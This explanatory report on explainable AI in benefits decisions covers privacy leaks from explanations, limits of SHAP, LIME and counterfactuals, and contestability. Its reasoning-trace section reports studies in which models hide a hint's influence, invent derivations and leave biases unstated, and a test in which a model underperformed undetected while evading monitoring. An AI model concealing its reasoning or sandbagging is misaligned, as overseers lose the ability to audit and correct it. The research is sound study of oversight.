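Δ = *M*(*o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*o*, *K*, *Q*)

Δ is the increase in an attack's success, *M*, when the attacker sees the explanation, *e*, as well as the model's output, *o*. Everything else has to stay the same, including what the attacker already knows, *K*, and the number of queries, *Q*. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind with a model that reads brain waves to tell whether a person's eyes are open. Membership inference was 58% accurate without counterfactual explanations and 77% accurate with them, so Δ was 19 percentage points.

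Many studies change several things at once, which makes explanations look more dangerous than they are. Oksuz and colleagues give the example of an attack on image classifiers that scored above 0.9 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Babaei and colleagues used. A version of that attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from the new technique rather than the explanations. An agency deciding whether to release explanations needs to know how much risk they add, because it will release its decisions either way.

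None of these experiments attacked a working benefits system. Some of the attacks need hundreds of queries, or a set of people whose membership the attacker already knows, and these remain laboratory results for an agency that explains only real decisions. The more realistic risks are that someone calculates an income from a partner's letter, that a counterfactual includes a recognisable neighbour, or that a file of attributions leaks, because these require much less.

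### What differential privacy protects

The best-known mathematical defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what comes out of a calculation. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *y* be two datasets that differ by one record. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

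Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*]

The parameter ε (epsilon), or privacy budget, sets the strength of differential privacy's guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The limit rises to a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. That last limit guarantees very little, although real attacks may reveal much less than it allows. To train a model with differential privacy, developers cap each record's influence at every step and add random noise. The usual version also allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

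An explanation that uses only a model trained with differential privacy cannot weaken the guarantee for people in the training data. But the guarantee does not cover the person whose score the agency is explaining. In the income example, someone could still work out the €1,800 figure from the attribution even if the agency had trained its linear model with differential privacy. Oksuz and colleagues make this distinction repeatedly, and it is important for an agency because its most realistic leaks concern current claimants and their households.

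Differential privacy also makes models less accurate. In *Explanations Leak*, the accuracy of the brain-wave model fell from 96% to 90% at ε = 10 and to 82% at ε = 1. A second model, which used Wi-Fi signals to identify the building a device was in, fell from 100% to 86% and 40% at the same settings. If protecting the people in its training data lowered a benefits model's accuracy from 96% to 82%, the model would misclassify 1,800 of every 10,000 new claims instead of 400.

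Counterfactuals also weakened the protection from differentially private training. On the brain-wave data, they raised the accuracy of membership inference from 27% to 79% at ε = 3, and from 26% to 43% at ε = 1. These figures are hard to interpret, since an attack with 26% accuracy does worse than guessing on an even mix of members and non-members. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than its size. One likely cause is that the researchers generated the counterfactuals with NICE, which uses real records. Differentially private training covers the model, but not a separate explanation method that uses the original data.

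### Vaguer explanations and their price

An agency can instead change the explanation and leave the model as it is. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and found that, with their usual settings, they leaked up to 74.9% more about membership than earlier work had reported. The researchers then adjusted the methods' settings or, for methods that had none, capped extreme attributions, removed very small ones and added noise. These changes cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. By comparison, training the same models with differential privacy reduced the models' performance by 2.5% to 10%.

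This is encouraging, but the tests used only images, and the defences come with no mathematical guarantee. "Usefulness" also meant only how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for everyone would score perfectly on this measure, but it wouldn't help anyone contest a refusal.

A more relevant risk for an agency is that someone infers a sensitive attribute from the attributions. To reduce this risk, Allana, Dara and colleagues tried training on synthetic data, training with differential privacy and adding noise to the explanations. In the best case, the risk fell by 49.47% while the model and its explanations remained about as good as before, which is worthwhile but leaves about half of the risk.

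Rounding is simpler, and its effect is easy to calculate for a linear model. If the agency rounds attributions to whole points, "6 points" means an income between €1,775 and €1,825. If it rounds to the nearest five points, the 6 becomes a 5, and the income could be anywhere from €1,625 to €1,875. If it states only that income raised the score, the reader learns that the person earns more than €1,500. Even that may be too much if the income is a partner's, and the agency may then have to leave the line out or combine it with others.

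Synthetic counterfactuals solve the linkage problem because they describe a person who does not exist. SCFE produced no exact matches in any of Babaei and colleagues' datasets. But it also gave the attacker the best membership result on COMPAS, 0.69, so an invented example can still reveal information about the training data. Synthetic counterfactuals may also be implausible, and a claimant gains little from hearing, for example, that the council would have treated her differently if she were 19 with a 25-year work history.

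Limiting access has the fewest drawbacks. The agency can give attributions the same protection and deletion date as the payslips used to produce them, log who opens them, and stop its public calculator from explaining its results. It should also check every channel that could reveal personal data, since protecting one does not protect the others. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence that blurred a model's confidence scores but did not change its explanations, and attacks that used the explanations still worked well.

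A vague explanation can also hide errors from the claimant. Suppose the agency has recorded her income as €2,100 by mistake. The exact attribution would be 12 points, but if the agency told her only that "income raised your score", she would not notice the error, because her real income of €1,800 would also have raised it. The agency can avoid this by telling her the income figure it used, which is her own data and which she can check against her payslip without knowing anything about the model.

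## Does a reasoning trace show why the model answered as it did?

Storing a language model's reasoning trace exposes personal data, so an authority needs to know how useful the trace is as evidence. Many researchers assume that the trace is a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on that assumption. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

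### A true trace and a useful trace

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, each written step in a faithful trace must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the trace must include every critical factor. It does not have to record every calculation inside the model.

A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect a particular problem. Li and colleagues add that the reader, whom they call a monitor, must do better on new cases than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. Monitorability therefore depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as separate from faithfulness and leaves faithfulness to other tests.

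Suppose the trace in the housing case includes the false claim that the consultant's letter gives no new address for Mr Hall. An official who opens the letter will spot the mistake, so the trace is monitorable for errors of this kind. But the model may have recommended refusal because of the neighbour's call, and would have done so even if it had read the address correctly. In that case the trace is useful without being faithful. A trace can also be faithful without being useful. It might accurately show that the model applied a rule about couples who are temporarily apart, but an official who doesn't know the rule might not notice that the model had misread it.

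### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a professor prefers option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In the housing case, the hint could be a manager's note in the file that reads "looks like another false claim".

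The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and three co-authors. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified the wrong answers in their written reasoning and never mentioned the pattern.

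Anthropic's 2025 study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" applied the test to models that write long traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers examined a model's internal computations as it solved a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written derivation looked like ordinary mathematics.

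*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because any short text about a large computation has to omit most of it. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing models more computation raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a good reason not to call a model deceptive because it omitted a hint, but it helps an auditor less, since a trace that omits the manager's note for an innocent reason still lacks information the auditor needs.

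The hint test has another weakness, which is that a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculated how much uncertainty this creates. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that produce the hinted answer when the hint is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. Then *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ is the smallest share of those answers that the hint can have caused. If a monitor flags a share *D* of the hinted answers as influenced, its detection rate *r* on the answers that the hint really caused lies in this range:

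max(0, (*D* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ *r* ≤ min(1, *D*/*R*)

Suppose the council tests 100 files. The model recommends refusal in 60 when the manager's note is included and in 10 when it is left out, and a monitor flags 30 of the 60. The note caused at least 50 refusals. The monitor caught 60% of those if all 30 flags fall among them, and 40% if 10 flags fall on refusals that would have happened anyway. If the model had recommended 40 refusals without the note, the monitor's catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the test would not show how well the monitor works. A measure that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025 gives only the upper end of the range, so it can make monitors look better than they are.

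Other tests change the trace instead of the question. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes one that cuts the trace off after each sentence and asks the model to answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after two sentences of a twelve-sentence trace, the other ten probably did not produce it, although the paper notes that reasoning written after a conclusion can still be faithful. Davies and Bearman add that a model could hide information in its exact wording. Researchers check for this by rewording the trace and seeing whether the model does worse. No single test catches every way a trace can mislead, and no leading developer publishes a full set of results.

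### Ordinary questions and applications

Planted hints, such as a professor's opinion on the right answer, are artificial and seldom appear in government files. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without such hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which a yes to one implied a no to the other.

A reasoning trace can look reasonable on its own but conflict with the same model's trace for a related question. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first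 question and 126 of 200 runs of the reversed one.

Such contradictions appeared in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints only a quarter of the time, so a supplier could present it as almost perfectly faithful or as mostly unfaithful by choosing the test. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could explain some of the contradictions. The council could still use the method by asking its model whether the couple live together and, in a separate run, whether they live apart.

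Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those a benefits office makes. They had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, and changed one detail about the applicant at a time. They counted a detail as a hidden influence if changing it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

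Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the model wrote in one trace that the applicant's debts were a decisive objection and in the other that good credit outweighed them. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 points and those who wrote formally by 4.4 points. If a benefits model had the same bias, a claimant's English would affect about 480 of every 10,000 decisions, and the model would give acceptable financial reasons for each refusal.

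The hidden effects of gender and ethnicity in these tests favoured women and minority applicants. But the researchers warn that changing a name may change other signals too, and that some hidden factors could be legitimate. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. An auditor could at least investigate such mentions.

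### How the information reached the model

A trace may also be less informative about material that the model retrieves itself. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval and gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts that revealed something about the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the user's politics appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

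For answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, it did so less often when the information came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

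Telling models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the difference in silent tailoring between information from the user's message and information from a tool in seven models, and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what they took from the user's message. The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, look for tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the trace as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the information came from a tool.

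These experiments concerned the user's opinions, not evidence about a third person, so they don't show how a model would treat the neighbour's call. They do suggest that if the council's software retrieves an earlier note in which the official doubts the claimant, the model may tailor its recommendation to the note without recording this in the trace. The official would then mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion.

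### Two experiments that separate faithfulness from monitoring

Li and colleagues tested whether evidence for faithfulness is also evidence for monitorability, and vice versa. In one experiment, models checked computer code for security flaws. When the researchers altered the numbers inside DeepSeek-14B that were associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected to its answers.

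The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. They matched the human label in 42% of 59 new cases, while labelling everything "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Of the 34 incorrect analyses across three different models, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect. In one case, it accepted a coherent explanation of how certain characters would make a program overflow its memory, but human reviewers rejected the explanation as technically impossible.

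Two human experts who labelled the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either. This suggests that the jury had the information it needed but could not judge the reasoning. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that monitors get wrong, and a jury of models from three companies was better at separating correct analyses from the rest. Even so, a council that uses a language model to check another model's traces should first compare the checking model's verdicts with those of experienced officials.

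In the other experiment, the monitor succeeded. The researchers added a sentence to exam questions saying that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. On 48 of 398 questions, DeepSeek-14B answered correctly without the sentence but gave the professor's answer with it. The monitor, GPT-5.4, then correctly classified 22 selected cases as swayed or unswayed. But it had the answer key, and a rule based only on the final answer would also have classified all 22 correctly.

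In the selected set, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor. The researchers tried seven ways of finding where in the model the professor's opinion took effect. All seven failed, so nobody knows whether the mentions accurately describe how the opinion affected the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the evidence justifies using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not presenting the trace as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Even monitoring would be harder for the council, because it has no known correct answer for where Mr Hall lives.

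### When the model has to write out the steps

A reasoning trace is better evidence of why a model answered as it did when the model could not do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a trace can play two roles. It can justify an answer the model has already settled on, in which case it need not include the real reason. Or the model can use the trace to work out the answer, and then it cannot leave the steps out and still get the answer.

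Emmons and colleagues had tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment with eleven models from six families, using science questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

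All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance, frequently without mentioning them. The rate at which a model followed hints without mentioning them was 3 percentage points above chance for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this rate fell close to chance for most models, and for GPT-5.5 it fell to 5 points above chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always disclosed this in its trace.

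The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to follow a complex hint silently or were less willing to follow it once they had worked it out in writing. Models also differ in which tasks they need written steps for. Most of those tested needed them to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. Models often wrote about hints they could have decoded silently, which is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that models might stop doing this if developers trained them against a monitor.

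OpenAI's "Monitoring monitorability" study supports the use of traces more broadly. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the study tests whether a monitor can detect the influence of a planted change, find a valid route to a correct answer, or spot behaviour such as cheating on a coding task. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the study found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. Fu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which monitors caught more cheating on coding tasks when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and outputs.

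A model's account of its reasoning can also help people predict what it will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to predict things such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and to explain their predictions. Other models then guessed how each model would answer a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses, and reasoning traces gave similar results. If 80% of guesses were right without an explanation, removing 30% of the wrong ones would raise that to 86%.

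But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that read them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An official should therefore not assume that a model will apply a principle from one trace to the next case.

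Traces may be less useful for auditing newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and a benefits model has no obvious reason to evade its auditors, but OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing methods that do not depend on the trace.

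### Which government tasks need written steps?

Calculations are the clearest example. To work out the claimant's housing benefit, a model has to add up six months of payslips, convert the total into a weekly income and apply the rate at which the benefit falls as income rises. Counting a citizenship applicant's days abroad is similar. Most models would probably write these steps down, and a reader could see if a model had counted a payslip twice. An auditor could also redo the sum without the trace, so the trace is mainly useful for showing where the mistake happened.

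Deciding whether Mr Hall lives with the claimant, whether an asylum seeker is credible or whether a visitor intends to go home takes judgement rather than a long calculation. A model could reach a view on such questions while reading the file and then write an argument for it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, studied problems that call for analysis or common sense and found that reasoning models often used the trace to justify an answer they had already reached. Models trained on another model's reasoning relied much more on the trace to reach their answers. The study did not test government decisions, but its results suggest that traces are the weakest evidence of why a model answered as it did when nobody can check the answer with arithmetic.

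Many decisions combine judgement and calculation. The council's refusal depends on a judgement that the couple live together and a calculation that their joint income is too high. An auditor could reasonably trust the trace more on the income than on the household. When a model summarises an interview, the trace may be little help in finding the most serious error, which is overlooking part of the transcript, because the model will not mention what it overlooked.

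### What an auditor may infer

An auditor can use a trace to find mistakes whether or not it is faithful, because comparing a written claim with a document does not require knowing what happened inside the model. If the trace includes the claim that the consultant's letter contains no new address, the auditor can read the letter. If it includes the claim that a couple who spend three nights a week together always count as living together, the auditor can look up the rule.

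A mistake in the reasoning trace did not necessarily cause the refusal. Barez and colleagues describe models that correct an error without recording the correction, for instance by calculating one side of a triangle as 16 cm and then using the right length, 13 cm, in the next step. A wrong address in the trace is a good reason for an official to reconsider the claim on the correct facts, but it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have recommended approval. Similarly, a reference to the neighbour's call doesn't prove that the call was decisive.

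The auditor can infer very little from what the trace omits. Even if it never mentions the claimant's nationality or her poor English, either could have influenced the recommendation. To find out, the auditor would have to change one of these details in many files and compare the results, as in the loan experiment. This would show how the model tends to treat such claimants, but an effect of four or five percentage points would not show whether the detail changed this woman's result.

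## What can a post-hoc explanation prove about a decision?

A scoring model produces no reasoning trace, so any explanation of a score comes from a separate calculation. If the claimant in the housing case appeals, the council could show a tribunal the feature attribution, which assigned the largest share of her score to the neighbour's call. This might help the tribunal understand how the model treated her file, but it cannot show that Mr Hall lives in the flat, because it describes only the model. It also doesn't show that anonymous calls cause anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that most attributions are associations measured against a comparison group, and that people often misread them as causal effects.

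### Two correct explanations of one score

The earlier two-input model scores a claim 0.50 with only an anonymous tip, 0.30 with only irregular earnings and 0.80 with both. For a claim with both, SHAP assigned 0.40 to the tip and 0.20 to the earnings. A method that removes one fact at a time and measures how far the score drops would give 0.50 and 0.30. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and nothing in the model determines which measure the council should use.

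Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They expected the methods to produce different numbers, but to agree on which facts mattered most and the direction of their effect. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, the data scientist either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

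*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four attribution methods to one person's record in an income model and got four markedly different results. The result of a single method also depends on its settings and often on the comparison group. In the earlier linear model, a monthly income of €1,800 added 6 points compared with the average of €1,500. If the council compares the claimant only with working claimants, who earn €1,900 on average, the same income lowers her score by 2 points.

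The explanation also depends on which model the developers trained. Bordt and colleagues compared two models that made the same prediction for 94% of people, and found that the models' SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. They also trained a cancer classifier to 96% accuracy and then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

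When methods disagree, researchers usually can't check which is right, because nobody knows the true attribution. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial data from known rules. Each record contained 20 facts, of which only five or six affected the outcome. When the rule was linear, SHAP found 80% of the most important facts and LIME found 92%. When the effect of one fact depended on another, the figures fell to 48% and 37%, and SHAP assigned half of its total attribution to facts that were noise. Some of that attribution may have been accurate, because the model had memorised its training data and may have used the noise.

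Explanation methods still often disagree. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, recommends treating disagreement as a reason to investigate and agreement as a sign that the result is not a quirk of one technique. A council could do this with little effort by running several methods on each contested score and storing all the results. Agreement is still weak evidence because, as Katakam points out, it measures how closely the methods resemble each other, not whether they are right.

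### Choosing a convenient explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation has something to lose. A developer looking for a fault in the model is in a cooperative setting, while a council defending a refusal is in an adversarial one.

In the two-input model, a claim with both irregular earnings and a tip scores above the review threshold of 0.70. The council could truthfully tell the claimant that with regular earnings her score would have been 0.50, so nobody would have reviewed her claim. It need not mention that without the tip her score would have been 0.30, and it would even have a respectable reason for leaving this out, since the omission protects the neighbour. But the claimant can do little about her past earnings, while the tip may be false.

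In a standard credit dataset with 20 facts per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example in which switching between explanation methods was enough to bring every fact about a person into an explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also deliberately make the LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless for a model that decides purely on race or gender.

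Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the explanations an organisation supplies and test the model directly. The examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and anyone who can run the model can run their own tests. This is good advice for an auditor, but a claimant usually can't run the model.

The council could fix the explanation method, settings and comparison group before it decides any cases, and then use them for everyone. This would stop it from picking a convenient explanation for one claimant, although it could still pick a convenient method at the start.

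### When an explanation adds nothing to the score

A reader may learn very little about the model even from an honest explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a reader can conclude from an explanation that they could not conclude from the score alone.

Suppose the claimant earns €1,800 a month, and the council tells her that her claim went to review but would not have if she had earned €1,600. Suppose she also knows that the model is a decision tree, which sorts claims through a series of yes-or-no tests, and that this tree has only one test. The test must be on income, with a cut-off between €1,600 and €1,800. She can therefore conclude that every claim with an income above €1,800 goes to review.

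If the decision tree can have any number of splits, the same counterfactual shows her the result for only one hypothetical claim. The model might still send claims at €1,590 and €1,610 to review, or treat someone a year older quite differently.

To make this precise, let *F* be the set of all models that the claimant considers possible. Once she knows her score, she can rule out the models that would have given her a different one, which leaves *F*(predict). The explanation lets her rule out those that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves *F*(explain). Now take a random sample *S* of other records, and let *F*(…)|*S* be all the patterns of results that the remaining models can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

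Pr[ *F*(explain)|*S* ⊊ *F*(predict)|*S* ] > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern of results for other people that the score alone left possible.

Günther and colleagues proved under what conditions common explanation methods pass this test. One of these methods, Anchors, gives a rule, such as "claims with a tip and irregular earnings go to review", that holds for most similar records.

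| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the score changes with each fact), a close relative of LIME | Smooth models in general | Smooth models whose gradient is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors rule with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors rule without exceptions | None of the trees studied | Trees of any depth |
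| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Trees of any depth, smooth models | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | None of the models studied | Trees of any depth, smooth models |

The negative results have a common cause. A tree of unlimited depth can always have a tiny extra branch that reproduces the explanation for one claimant and leaves everyone else's results unchanged. A tree with *K* levels of questions can give at most 2^*K* different results, or eight for three levels, so it has room for only a limited number of these branches. The closest possible counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that no record closer to the claimant's would have got a different result. Practical search methods don't offer this guarantee.

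Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. They also hold when the organisation acts in good faith.

This test is demanding because an explanation passes only if it rules something out with certainty. A tree trained on real claims is unlikely to have a strange branch next to every claimant. Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability. The theorems also assume that facts vary continuously, as income does, but a tip is either on file or not. Sometimes only one imaginary claim matters, as when the council reruns the model without the neighbour's call to see whether the claim would still have gone to review.

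An authority can make its explanations more informative by adding facts about the model's simplicity or stability. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes, for example, reporting the region around a record within which the result stays the same. The council could tell the claimant that it had tested every income from €1,500 to €1,650 and that none would have sent her claim to review, so she would know that the €1,600 example was not an isolated result.

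### An error somewhere nearby

A refused claimant wants to know whether the decision about her was wrong, and an account of how the model works answers a different question. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability. Recourse means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a better one, such as by paying off a debt before applying for another loan. Contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong when the organisation made it. If the woman in the housing case already lives alone, she has nothing to change. Advice to keep Mr Hall's car off the street might get her next claim approved, but it would not show that the council had misjudged this one.

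To judge whether a decision was wrong, Freiesleben and colleagues use the organisation's own standards. Suppose the council wants to review claims that are incorrect, and accepts some mistakes by reviewing every claim with more than a 70% chance of being incorrect. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of incorrect claims among people with the facts *x*. The council should then review a claim if *p*(*x*) > 0.70. In practice it has only the model's estimate of *p*, and the facts on file, which may contain errors. A claimant could try to prove any of four things, from strongest to weakest:

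- The decision does not match the truth, because her claim is correct.
- The decision does not match what her true facts justify under the council's own threshold.
- The model makes a wrong decision about some record similar to hers.
- The model's estimate is off for some record similar to hers, even if no decision is wrong.

Only the first two are grounds for overturning her decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation from LIME, Anchors or a counterfactual method conflicts with common sense, the conflict establishes at most the last two.

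In one example using real credit data, a model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. This is absurd, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the applicant cannot tell whether the model was wrong to reject the smaller loan or would have been wrong to approve the larger one.

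A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how the second case can arise. Suppose a lender should approve applicants whose true chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model estimates double the true chance for everyone below that level. An applicant with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender correctly rejects them. A very similar applicant with a 26% chance gets 52%, and the lender wrongly approves them. If the first applicant learns about the second, they have found a real error, but that error doesn't entitle them to a loan.

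Anchors has the same limitation. Its rule may cover some people who clearly deserve the opposite result, but the person contesting the decision may not be one of them. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so proving that it made one in a similar case does little to help a claimant.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make an organisation change its decision by its own standards.

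A post-hoc explanation can show that a wrong input affected a decision. Suppose the council entered a payslip twice, which made the claimant's earnings look irregular, and her score falls to 0.62 once an official corrects the mistake. The council can hardly use the original score to defend the review, because its own model gives a different result with the right facts. To find such errors, the claimant needs to see the facts on file and have the council rerun the model with corrected ones.

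A claimant may also have evidence that the model did not use. The council's model probably doesn't use Mr Hall's new tenancy agreement, for example. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that, with ideal models, using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models are not ideal, and the council has no model that uses tenancy agreements. An official therefore has to weigh the agreement, and the claimant has to explain why it matters.

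The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can lead to models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the council trains 100 such models, of which 70 would send her claim to review and 30 would not. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her. So if the council picked its model at random from this group, the chance that it picked one that is wrong about her is

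P(wrong) ≥ min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

The comparison assumes that her facts are correct. The disagreement among the models shows that her result depended partly on chance, but it doesn't prove that her review was unjustified, since most of the models support it. Even if all 100 models agreed, that wouldn't prove the review was justified, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

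*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes an "individual conflict ratio" to report how much different models' predictions about a person conflict. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which studied medical models, found fewer conflicting predictions when several models were combined and could withhold a prediction. A council could similarly withhold the score when its models give conflicting results and let an official decide which claims to review.

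Conflicts between models may be less common than this suggests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many equally good models can exist and still agree about most people. A conflict also matters less if an official would have reached the same decision with either score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, reports that earlier research generally did not test whether such conflicts affect people's final decisions.

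### Whose data does this evidence need?

| Evidence | What the claimant needs | Whose data it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The facts on file and a rerun with corrected ones | Her own, unless an input concerns someone else |
| Ignored evidence | A list of the facts the model used and a chance to add others | Her own, plus anything about others in the documents she adds |
| Disagreement between models | The number of models on each side | Hers for the result, but other people's past cases for training the models |

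The claimant does not need to see another claimant's file for any of these, so a council can provide some of the strongest evidence without releasing much third-party data. Checking inputs is the easiest place to start.

The housing case is harder than most because some of the important facts concern other people. The claimant can confirm that the council has a tip on file, but she cannot check whether it is true without learning what the neighbour alleged. The tenancy agreement belongs to Mr Hall, so she may need his help to get it.

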